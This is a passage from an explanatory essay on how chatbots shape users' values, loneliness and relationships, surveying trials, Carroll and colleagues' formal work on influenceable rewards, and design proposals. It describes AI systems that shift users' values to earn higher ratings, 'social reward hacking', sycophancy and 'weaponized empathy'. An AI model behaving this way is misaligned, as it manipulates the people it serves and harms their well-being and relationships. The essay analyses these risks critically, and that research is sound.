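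The trial also gives the most direct evidence that repeated contact can have effects that a single conversation does not. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table shows how many points higher ratings were with warm chatbots than with cold ones, on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | After a month of conversations | A month after one conversation |
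|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Belief that AI systems really are conscious | +4.9 | +0.9 (not significant) |

People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but not to having one conversation or many, so the comparison between the two columns is less reliable than the figures within each. The results also don't show whether a single conversation had no effect or an effect that faded within the month.

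Attachment and the wish for AI companionship were highest with moderately warm chatbots, and people reacted against the warmest ones. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that had the strongest effect.

Four weeks with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with four weeks with a cold one. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics (0.06 standard deviations). They were no worse off than people who had talked only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. That would mean discussing politics improved emotional health, which is odd, and this comparison was not randomised either.

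Effects on loneliness may be too small for most trials to detect. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes an experiment from the research network CESifo that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. It found that chatbot conversations could leave people lonelier. A sample that large could reveal effects that Guingrich and Graziano had almost no chance of detecting.

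### Taking the chatbot away

Most of these trials gave people a chatbot to talk to, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had people stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The one-day group served as the control, and its short break was meant to make both groups feel they were in the same kind of study.

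Compared with the control group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely (0.10 standard deviations). They also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly, and they spent about as long working as before.

About 84% of these participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of their collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. A machine can therefore reduce contact between people without influencing them as a companion would. If the woman asks the chatbot about her boiler instead of asking her brother, who is a plumber, she loses an easy reason to ring him.

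Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely (by 0.16 standard deviations). They also said they were using AI less than the control group, which may be why the difference lasted, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference in use. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, which adds to the uncertainty.

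Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks. Someone who expects two weeks without ChatGPT to be good for her may make more effort to see friends, or rate herself as less lonely. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. Expectations alone do not clearly explain why the length of past use would matter, but this was one of several comparisons and needs repeating.

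### A year on Character.AI

The longest of these studies of companion chatbots has no experimental control. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking with artificial characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still use them intensively a year later, and to confide in them more. Those who remained heavily engaged reported spending less time with other people in person and having lower well-being.

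The associations were tiny. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intensive was indirectly associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Initial use had no significant direct link with well-being after the researchers accounted for continued use and earlier well-being.

Attrition, the loss of participants between surveys, is a serious problem here because 63% of people did not return. Many had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use at the start, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being. If heavy users who were doing well were especially likely to drop out, the remaining heavy users would make the chatbots look more harmful than they were.

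Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating from the first survey how likely each person was to return, and including that estimate in their analysis. The correction helps with differences the first survey recorded, but much less with events during the year, such as a new relationship that made someone happier and less interested in both the chatbot and the survey.

Even if nobody had dropped out of the study, it would be unclear what caused what, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Suppose the woman fell out with her family in the spring, stopped visiting them, became unhappy and began to talk with the chatbot for longer. Her answers would fit the theory that chatbots displace people and make their users unhappy, even though the quarrel had caused all three changes. Adjusting for her well-being a year earlier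 would not solve the problem, because she was fine then.

More frequent surveys can show which change tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they instead found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

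Loneliness could lead to more chatbot use and chatbot use to more loneliness, which would be worse for a lonely user than either effect alone. But the order of events does not prove cause. If a friend becomes less available in the months before moving away, a person might start using a chatbot before reporting loneliness, even though the friend's departure explains both.

### Norms, relationships, well-being and values compared

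The table groups the main results by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Study | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and beliefs about AI | Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Before and after; no no-AI group | Greater acceptance of care, friendship and intimate disclosure |
| Norms and beliefs about AI | Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm and cold chatbots | More people saw a warm chatbot as a friend and believed AI is conscious |
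| Relationships | Shi and colleagues | 4 weeks | Personal and other topics | Preference for support moved from people towards AI |
| Relationships | Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Neutral chatbot; no-AI group not in the main results | Lower social satisfaction, same time with others |
| Relationships and loneliness | Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant overall effect |
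| Relationships and loneliness | Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | One day without AI | Less loneliness and more contact in person |
| Loneliness and dependence | Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Different formats and topics; no no-AI group | No significant effect of format or topic |
| Well-being | Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm and cold chatbots | No detectable effect |
| Well-being | Zhang and colleagues | About a year | Lighter users; nothing randomised | Slightly lower with sustained use |
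| Moral judgements | Teng and colleagues | One session, follow-up after 2 weeks | Small talk with a chatbot | Ratings of the discussed cases still differed from the first ratings |

None of the longer trials measured moral values, and the conversations in Teng and colleagues' study all took place in one session. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it measured people's general tendencies to judge by consequences (utilitarian) and by moral rules (deontological) across 20 dilemmas. The 124 participants judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with a language model programmed to take a moral position, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. But they were tested on the same dilemmas they had discussed, so they could have remembered what the model recommended without applying its outlook to anything new.

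Personality has a slightly longer record, thanks to the trials of coaching apps, but those participants had asked for help in changing.

The fastest changes in the table are in people's views of what they may reasonably do with chatbots. Until a few years ago, most people had little reason to hold a firm view on this, and they learn much of what they know about it from a week of use. The woman, by contrast, has had decades to decide what she owes her family, and many other people have a stake in her answer. She could accept the chatbot as a friend within days and still feel just as obliged to visit her mother on Sunday.

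## When it is acceptable for a machine to change someone's values

Suppose that after a year the chatbot had weakened the woman's sense of duty to her family. She might have found the idea appalling beforehand and be grateful afterwards. Any machine built to satisfy people's values faces this problem, because it can succeed either by bringing a person's life closer to what she wants or by changing her wants to suit the life she already has. The second is sometimes easier, and the person may sincerely approve of the result.

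A woman's approval doesn't settle whether it is acceptable for a machine to change her values. Suppose her assistant can either leave her values alone and help her arrange her mother's care, or persuade her to care less about family duty and more about independence. She scores each month of her life out of 10, and the score depends on which values she uses.

| | Assistant leaves her values alone | Assistant shifts her values |
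|---|---|---|
| Score by her original values | 6 | 3 |
| Score by her later values | 6 | 9 |

Leaving her alone scores higher by her original values (6 to 3), but the shift scores higher by her later values (9 to 6). She need not be wrong about any fact in either case. A company that surveyed its users would see only half of the table, because people answer with the values they have at the time. Users whose values the assistant had left alone would report a 6, and users whose values it had changed would report a 9. Nobody would report the 3, which is the shift's score by the original values.

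### Eight rules and what they cost

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models of AI decision-making use one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores the move from situation s to situation s′ by action a. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the situation. The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every θ that the person could reach, as in the woman's case.

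One natural rule is to score each month by the values she holds when it begins. An assistant that leaves her values alone scores 6 every month. One that shifts them scores 3 in the first month, while she still has her original values, and 9 every later month. Both total 12 after two months, but after three months the assistant that shifts her values has 21 and the other has 18. An assistant that plans at least three months ahead will therefore change her values, although she would object at the start.

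Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where there are two sets of values and people cannot return to the first after changing to the second. If people rate life after the change higher in the long run than they ever could without it, a system that follows this rule and plans far enough ahead will change their values. In their example, a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist because he will later enjoy material he would originally have hated.

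Making a system plan less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait attracts people immediately but makes them trust the website less later, so a system that plans only for the short term will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

The next table applies the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare. It assumes that her values would have stayed the same without the assistant, and that the assistant plans at least three months ahead unless a rule forbids it.

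| Rule | Values that judge the outcome | Choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she holds each month | Shift | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Shift | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Initial | Those she started with | Leave | Can hold her to values she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Leave | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
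| Constrained real-time | Those she holds each month, with no influence on them allowed | Leave | May leave the assistant with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those she holds now, looking one month ahead | Leave | Makes the assistant less capable and still allows quick manipulation |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | Leave | Often allows only inaction |

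Judging a change by someone's initial values may not even protect those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. An assistant that follows his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there after he comes to hate it, because his earlier self would have approved.

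Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every set of values rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects one for which any alternative rated higher by some values is rated lower by others. Shifting the woman's values fails the first test because her original values rate it 3 and doing nothing 6. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that doing nothing always passes and will often be the only option that does. Carroll and colleagues concede this, but add that if nothing else passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

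Current training methods resemble the two rules under which a machine would choose the shift. Recommender systems that maximise clicks are close to the real-time rule. Training on human ratings is close to the final rule, because raters judge a reply after any flattery in it could have affected them. These comparisons are simplified, but they fit experimental findings on sycophancy.

A standard for acceptable influence has to consider more than the scores. Suppose the woman grew up believing that daughters should do all the caring and sons none, and over several months the assistant's questions lead her to doubt this. Sharing the work with her brother scores 3 by her original values, because it feels like neglect, and 9 by her later ones. These are the same numbers as before, yet many people who objected to the first shift would welcome this one. Carroll and colleagues report a similar reversal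 when they keep the mathematics of the conspiracy example and change the story.

### Keeping values as they are

Many people would probably prefer a machine that leaves their values alone. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents rejected AI that was biased or influenced users' opinions, more than rejected any other trait. But 49% asked for truthfulness, the most common request, and a truthful answer will often change someone's opinion.

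A machine may also be unable to avoid all influence. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested a language model whose instructions named no values and barred it from advocating any, recommending an action or settling the user's dilemma. People's priorities still moved towards what psychologists call personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) and away from values that govern relations with others. The shift was temporary, and perhaps the conversation only made people think more about some values. But the shift was in the direction that would matter to the woman and her family.

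In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn that a machine trained to leave people's views unchanged might learn to stop them changing their minds even when they wanted to. It could, for example, steer the woman away from a conversation that might soften her view of her brother.

The example of the daughter who believes she must do all the caring raises a different objection. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has fitted it to the options available. Jon Elster's classic illustration is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, leaving those preferences alone also leaves the harm in place. Kanwal and Tran argue that comparing a machine's influence with no intervention is a good way to limit manipulation, but not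 in these cases.

This argument can justify too much, because a company that could dismiss its users' values as adaptive would have an excuse for almost any interference. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended many adaptive preferences as rational, provided the person endorses them. If a climber loses the use of her legs and comes to love painting, her love of painting is an adaptive preference, but nobody should try to talk her out of it.

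### Asking the person before or after

Prior consent works well when people know what they are agreeing to, as the users of the coaching apps did, but it is less useful when they later change their minds. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later orders it to ignore that instruction and get her fast food. Her earlier instruction was clear, but that doesn't show that it should still bind her.

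The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't consent in advance to some choices in the usual way. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about. Having a first child is Paul's best-known example. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), AI predictions can make this uncertainty look ordinary. An assistant could estimate how many hours a week the woman would spend caring for her mother, but not what she would come to value by doing it.

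A chatbot usually influences people less dramatically than parenthood does, which makes consent difficult in a different way. If the woman's values shifted a little each evening for a year, there was no particular evening when anyone could have asked her to agree to the change.

Her later self at least knows how things turned out. Some people look back with regret, and their judgement is then valuable. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. They found users who had sent personal messages drafted by the chatbot and later felt that the words were not theirs, with "it wasn't me" a recurring phrase.

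When a machine has changed someone's values, the person's approval is weaker evidence about whether the change was acceptable than their regret would be, because the machine's influence may have produced the approval. Immediate approval is weaker still. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

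It also matters why the person changed. If the woman learned that her brother had been paying their mother's bills, her new opinion of him would be better informed than the old one. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that values can also change through drift, choice or transformation without becoming more rational. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that people may have unstable moral preferences because they have not yet settled on a view, in which case neither their earlier nor their later answer has much authority.

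The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to past, present and future selves together, an idea that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* applies to assistants. If the woman's later values have weight w and her original values have the rest, shifting her scores

3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w,

while leaving her alone scores 6. The shift wins whenever w is more than a half. This makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose w. The assistant also affects which later self has a say. It could instead have made the woman more devoted to her family, and that woman would have scored the options differently.

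### Reflection and honest reasons

A more demanding standard is that people should endorse the change on reflection. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this among five limits on AI influence, requiring that a person looking back from the end of a period not be too dissatisfied with how it went. Used alone, this standard has the same weakness as asking the later self, because the woman who scores her new life at 9 would endorse the change.

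*Constructive Alignment* therefore adds a limit on how much a system may change someone. Δ(t) is the distance between the values the person would be expected to have at time t with the system and those expected under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The sum of Δ(t) over time must stay within a budget, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap. A lasting change uses up the budget at every step, so a shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps uses as much of it as a shift of 1 that lasts 10. The paper presents the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance at any one time.

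Under the other limits, a system should not make the beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate, set that person's short-term wants against deeper commitments, or close off options while it is unsure what the person wants. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the budget, the cap or how to measure values, so their proposal would need more work before anyone could apply it as a standard.

Machines may be able to help people reflect. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance before discussing it in a group. On average, their opinions moved in the same direction as those of people in the other two conditions, so there was no sign that the AI had steered them overall. During the discussion, the most extreme opinions in these groups moved closer together by 0.56, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other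 conditions. This convergence could reflect better understanding, or the AI could have led people to think about the issue in similar ways.

Another approach is to judge a change by how it happened. Sharma and colleagues consider a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less true to their values. The chatbot could do this to the woman by convincing her that her brother had missed a visit on purpose, by calling him "toxic" before she had made up her own mind, or by writing a cold message that she sent unchanged. By these criteria, a machine that imposed good values would also be at fault, because Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves.

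Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, although this was the most common severe problem. Rates were substantially higher for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These rates are for potential rather than actual harm.

This standard best distinguishes between the two stories with identical scores. An assistant that flatters the woman into neglecting her mother fails it, while one that asks her why only daughters should do the caring, and accepts whatever she answers, may pass. Applying the standard doesn't require deciding in advance which values she should end up with.

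But honesty, good reasons and freedom to leave are harder to ensure than they seem. A chatbot can mislead someone with true statements by choosing only those that support one side. The reasons it gives may also add little to its influence, since Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation without reasons was as persuasive as one with good reasons. A user who is free to end the conversation may be too attached to the chatbot to do so.

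The standard may also be too strict, because people acquire many of their values without hearing any reasons. Parents teach children to be kind partly through habit, as Aristotle recommended, and friends influence one another by example. If this is acceptable between people, it isn't obvious why a machine should always have to give reasons. The best answer is probably that a relationship with an AI always involves its developer, whose goals may differ from the user's, as *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) points out. A friend who earned money from every hour of conversation would also deserve closer scrutiny.

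### The dilemmas of socioaffective alignment

These standards apply to any machine that can influence values, including one that selects videos. *Socioaffective alignment* is a narrower aim for machines that people treat as partners. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* defines it as aligning an AI with human goals while taking into account how the AI and the user influence each other. The corresponding failure, which neither the company nor the user has to intend, is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

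The paper describes three dilemmas, each of which it links to a basic psychological need.

- **Present or long-term well-being (competence).** The chatbot can comfort the woman tonight, or it can encourage her to have the difficult conversation with her brother that she keeps putting off. Comfort gives her what she wants now, but people also need to feel that they can change their circumstances.
- **Autonomy.** An assistant that knows her well can help her make decisions that suit her. But people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so the same closeness makes it harder to tell whether a decision is her own.
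- **AI companionship or human bonds (relatedness).** The chatbot may relieve her loneliness, but if it never disagrees with her, she may become less able to cope with people who do.

The third dilemma has the most evidence behind it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who were more distressed at parting from the chatbot also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, especially if their chatbot had been warm. The researchers suggest this could create a cycle in which use increases demand. The link is only an association, and people who already wanted such a companion might also be sadder to lose one.

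The dilemmas are useful because they show that satisfying a user involves more than one goal. They do not show how much present comfort is worth giving up for later benefit, or who should decide. A chatbot that challenged the woman every evening for her own good could be as overbearing as a relative who did the same. In the paper, persuasion towards long-term goals is acceptable only if the user seeks it.

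### Public deliberation as a benchmark

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a measurable standard by comparing a chatbot's influence with the effect of a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again.

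The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants and 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues then asked 4,088 other Americans about the same proposals before and after a conversation with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters, chosen at random, discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel.

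After discussing the proposals for about ten minutes, people had moved their answers up or down by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on American political issues and 1.30 on chatbots, though some of that movement would occur whenever people answer the same questions twice. The average change on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for political issues and 0.01 for chatbots). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who discussed travel, but that group was only a third as large, so they were less likely to detect one.

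The models had similar effects on opinion, although people rated some of them much higher than others. GPT-5, for instance, did poorly on most of the ratings.

The chatbot conversations differed from the deliberative polls mainly in their effect on polarisation. On political issues, deliberation narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while conversations with chatbots left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Opinions in general became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. In a deliberative poll, people meet others who disagree with them, whereas a chatbot may agree with everyone.

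Deliberation is an attractive standard because people can accept it without first agreeing on what anyone should conclude. Participants also learn about the issues, and if they change their minds, it is probably because of information and reasons they have considered. However, the organisers decide what goes into the briefing, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that participants can only consider options that someone has chosen in advance. The result is also hypothetical, since it shows what the public might think after deliberating rather than what it thinks now. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that old polls become a poor guide as circumstances change.

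Another weakness is that the benchmark judges a process by its results. A chatbot could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by giving them bad arguments or only one side, as Kroner Dale and colleagues admit. They therefore do not want developers to train models to match the polls. Such training would teach a model to steer people towards an earlier group's average conclusion, which is nearly the opposite of helping them deliberate. The benchmark can thus offer mild reassurance when a chatbot matches the polls and a reason to investigate when it doesn't.

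The benchmark also measures opinions on policy, not values, and no deliberative poll will cover the woman's quarrel with her brother. The nearest equivalent might be to ask whether the chatbot changes her mind the way an evening of talking with several sensible friends would, if at least one of them liked her brother.

### Effects beyond the user's consent

The standards so far concern the person whose values change, but other people, such as her brother, also have to live with the result, and nobody asked for their consent. Even if everyone affected consented, a machine could still damage something they share.

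Suppose that each member of a family of four gains 2 points by taking personal troubles to a chatbot, which is always available. Each also loses 1 point for every other member who does the same, because relatives who never confide in each other grow apart. Each person is better off using the chatbot whatever the others do, but if all four use it, each gains 2 points and loses 3, so everyone is worse off than before. This could happen even if each of them had agreed to use it knowing fully what it would do to them.

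In *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, Jonker (2024) distinguishes value alignment from social alignment. Value alignment means getting a system to produce outcomes that fit people's goals. Social alignment concerns how the system affects the networks and norms through which people cooperate, even if it serves each user well. In Jonker's example, traders on the floor of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange used to depend on eye contact, reputation and returned favours. Electronic markets opened trading to anyone with a computer, but replaced those relationships with anonymous orders.

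*Alignment is social* argues that adding up everyone's preferences does not remove the problem, because societies do not get people to act well towards others merely by combining what individuals want. Jonker adds that people often cooperate before they have fixed goals, and form their goals by cooperating. The woman and her brother may only discover what they think is fair by arguing about it, and they might not have that argument if each had an assistant that served them perfectly.

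A standard beyond consent could protect bad norms. A family in which daughters do all the caring is cooperating, and an assistant that led one of them to object would disrupt that cooperation. Many norms have improved because individuals stopped going along with them. Jonker treats which forms of cooperation are worth having as a moral and political question, and does not propose to maximise cooperation or preserve its existing forms. That is reasonable, but it means that social alignment only identifies an effect, and someone must still judge whether that effect is good.

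### Becoming better by one's own lights

People often want to change, and a machine that refused to help them would be failing them. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the effort to acquire values one does not yet fully have "aspiration". For example, a student might take a music course because she hopes to love a kind of music that now bores her. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of an AI tutor or therapist.

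A wish to change can alter the scores in the example. If the woman already thought that she gave too little weight to her own life, the shift might score 7 instead of 3 under her original values. It would then score higher under both sets of values than the 6 for leaving her alone, so even ParetoUD would allow it. Many users of the coaching apps were probably in this position.

Even if machines did not influence people, advertisers, employers and relatives still would. Some of them give less weight to a person's considered wishes than a well-designed assistant could.

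A request to change covers only what the person asked for. Someone who wants to become more patient has not asked to become less attached to her family, and a chatbot that she consults every evening could affect both. The chatbot could also have given her the idea that she needed to change. She would be safer if she described the change she wanted at the start and named someone else to judge the result, such as a brother who doesn't consult the same chatbot.

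## Designing machines that respect values they can change

A developer who accepts that a chatbot may change its users has to decide how it should talk, what it should remember and what its training should reward. Each choice can weaken or strengthen a particular way the chatbot influences users, usually with some drawback for the user or the company. No combination of these choices removes the influence, because even a neutral reply can come across as approval.

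### How the machine treats its user

Developers commonly want a chatbot to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, argue that these criteria assess the content of replies but not how a machine treats the person it is talking to. For example, a message congratulating someone on a day's walking may be kind, but it sounds sarcastic if the person took no steps that day.

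Their alternative, an interactional ethics, assesses how a machine treats a particular person in a particular situation, and over a series of conversations. Some harms, such as condescension, hurt the user directly. In others, the machine leads the user to do something harmful, for instance by making the user feel guilty for ignoring it. Harm can also build up from trivial incidents, as when a chatbot keeps repeating a mistake the user has corrected. This gradual harm is the hardest to find by checking replies one at a time.

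Alberts and colleagues base their standard on respect, by which they mean treating someone as a person, whether or not one admires them. They derive three groups of duties from this idea of respect.

| What the machine should affirm | Some of the duties | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Don't manipulate; act for users only with permission; don't treat guesses about them as facts | It doesn't message her brother unless she asks it to |
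| Competence | Explain what might affect a choice; speak plainly; let users ask for extra help | It points out that it has heard only her side |
| Self-worth | Take users seriously; remember sensitive subjects; apologise only if the behaviour will change | It remembers that her mother's illness is a painful subject |

The duties draw on a psychological theory that people do better when they feel autonomous, capable and connected to others. Researchers have applied the theory widely in health care and education, but Alberts and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot that follows the duties affects users differently from one that does not.

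One weakness is that flattery can also make people feel capable and valued. Alberts and colleagues rule out patronising praise, but users in Cheng's experiments often thought the approving chatbot was fair. A company that asked users only whether they felt respected might therefore reward sycophancy.

Duties that protect only the user leave out the people the user talks about. A chatbot could treat a woman considerately while helping her think worse of her brother, who is not there to object. Developers could add a duty to absent people, such as not guessing at their motives, but users would then find the chatbot less satisfying to complain to.

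Alberts and colleagues also suggest that menus and buttons are sometimes better than conversation, because people can use them without feeling judged. Menus and buttons would weaken the social response itself. They would suit someone booking a care visit for her mother, but they would remove most of what the woman wants from her evening conversations.

### How it responds to rudeness and requests for praise

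Norm leakage, the proposed carry-over of habits from talking with AI to talking with people, depends partly on how the machine reacts. Gu and colleagues make five proposals for preventing it. Their concern is for the people users talk to afterwards, not for the machine, which they say cannot take offence.

| Proposal | What the chatbot would do | Closest evidence | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
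| Non-subservient stance | Stay neutral when users give blunt orders | People were more demanding with a supposed AI, though not significantly less polite | May seem cold |
| Calm assertiveness | Object to demeaning prompts without escalating | Munger's bots reduced racist language in some circumstances | May provoke users who enjoy a reaction |
| Explicit norms | Explain when a request is uncivil | The same experiment | May sound like a lecture |
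| Respect without flattery | Be polite but avoid unearned praise and agreement | Experiments comparing sycophantic chatbots with neutral or critical ones | Users may prefer a rival |
| Clear human-machine boundary | Make clear that it is a machine, especially when it shows emotion or hands over to a person | Conflicting | May encourage people to be demanding |

Nobody has tested whether the proposals prevent norm leakage. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they could reduce the leakage, increase it or have unintended effects. The case for avoiding flattery is the strongest because it doesn't depend on norm leakage. Sycophancy has already been shown to affect how people judge their own conflicts and how satisfied they are with other people.

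The proposal for a clear boundary between machines and humans is the most uncertain. Gu and colleagues hope that an obviously non-human voice or interface will help people keep their habits with machines separate. Kim and McGill's robot with X-ray vision gives this some support, since people seemed to contrast it with humans. But Tey and colleagues, and Harrell and Traeger, found that people treated others worse after dealing with a partner they believed was a machine, and a clearer boundary would make every user believe that. Honesty is still a good reason to have one, but developers shouldn't assume it will also stop people from treating others worse.

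Designing a chatbot to act as the user's equal could reduce norm leakage but also make the chatbot more persuasive. Users might be less likely to order an equal about, but they might also care more about its opinion. TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals* reports on an OpenAI persona with instructions along these lines.

### What the machine knows about its user's values

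Researchers call a machine "value-aware" if it can understand what people consider important and prioritize it in its decisions. A value-aware care robot might learn that a patient cares about privacy and knock before entering. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more likely to follow a robot that seems to have this ability.

In the experiment, 17 students and researchers at Ghent University each sat with two robotic heads, one on either side. In each of 21 trials, they saw images representing a value and chose which of two words described the images better. The experimenters had picked images that fitted both words about equally well, so there was no right answer. The robots then announced their own choices, and participants could change theirs.

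In a separate task, the robots described pictures. The value-aware robot related them to human life, remarking of one that it is wonderful to have someone who takes care of you. The other commented on visual features, such as pastel colours. Fourteen participants correctly identified the value-aware robot. The published percentages imply these results:

| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials | Changed answers |
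|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

Participants changed their answers far more often when both robots disagreed with them, but they did not follow the value-aware robot significantly more than the other one. This is only weak evidence that value awareness makes no difference, because the comparison is based on four changed answers. Whenever only one robot disagreed, the other supported the participant, so nobody faced a value-aware robot alone. Participants also gave at least their first seven answers before hearing the robots describe any pictures.

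The robots followed a script and had no information about the participants' own values. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a robot that talks about values, not how they respond to a chatbot that has learned what one person cares about. Participants still rated the value-aware robot as more loyal (4.3 against 3.8 on a six-point scale), and people may be more willing to take advice from a machine that seems loyal to them.

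Chatbots can already form a rough picture of their users' values. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and a language model then used the conversations to predict their answers to a standard values questionnaire. The predictions agreed moderately well with people's own answers, but overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. If the woman's chatbot made the same mistakes, its advice would suit someone who cares more about independence and less about family duty than she does.

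After seeing the results, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a machine uses its apparent understanding to mislead someone. Anyone who knows a person's values can choose the argument most likely to persuade them. A company that sold places in care homes could have its chatbot tell the woman that a home would give her back her freedom, and tell her brother that their mother deserved professional care. Both statements might be true, but the company would have chosen them for their effect.

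Personal information does not always make a chatbot more persuasive, and it made no significant difference in Jiang and colleagues' short debates. But someone who talked to a chatbot about their family every evening for a year would give it much more information, and might also trust it more.

A developer could reduce the risk by storing less, but the chatbot would then give less useful advice. Alberts and colleagues suggest showing users in plain language what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct it. Users could then also correct outdated estimates, such as a record of the woman's resentment from six months ago. However, a list of inferred values is a form of feedback, and feedback can change how people describe themselves. If the chatbot listed independence as the woman's highest value, she might start to agree. The list should therefore show the evidence for each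 entry and how uncertain the entry is.

### What training rewards

How a machine is trained is probably the most important design choice, because it affects every conversation. Training on immediate ratings favours replies that please people, because they rate a reply before they know its consequences. An alternative is to ask them to rate it again later, when they know how the advice turned out.

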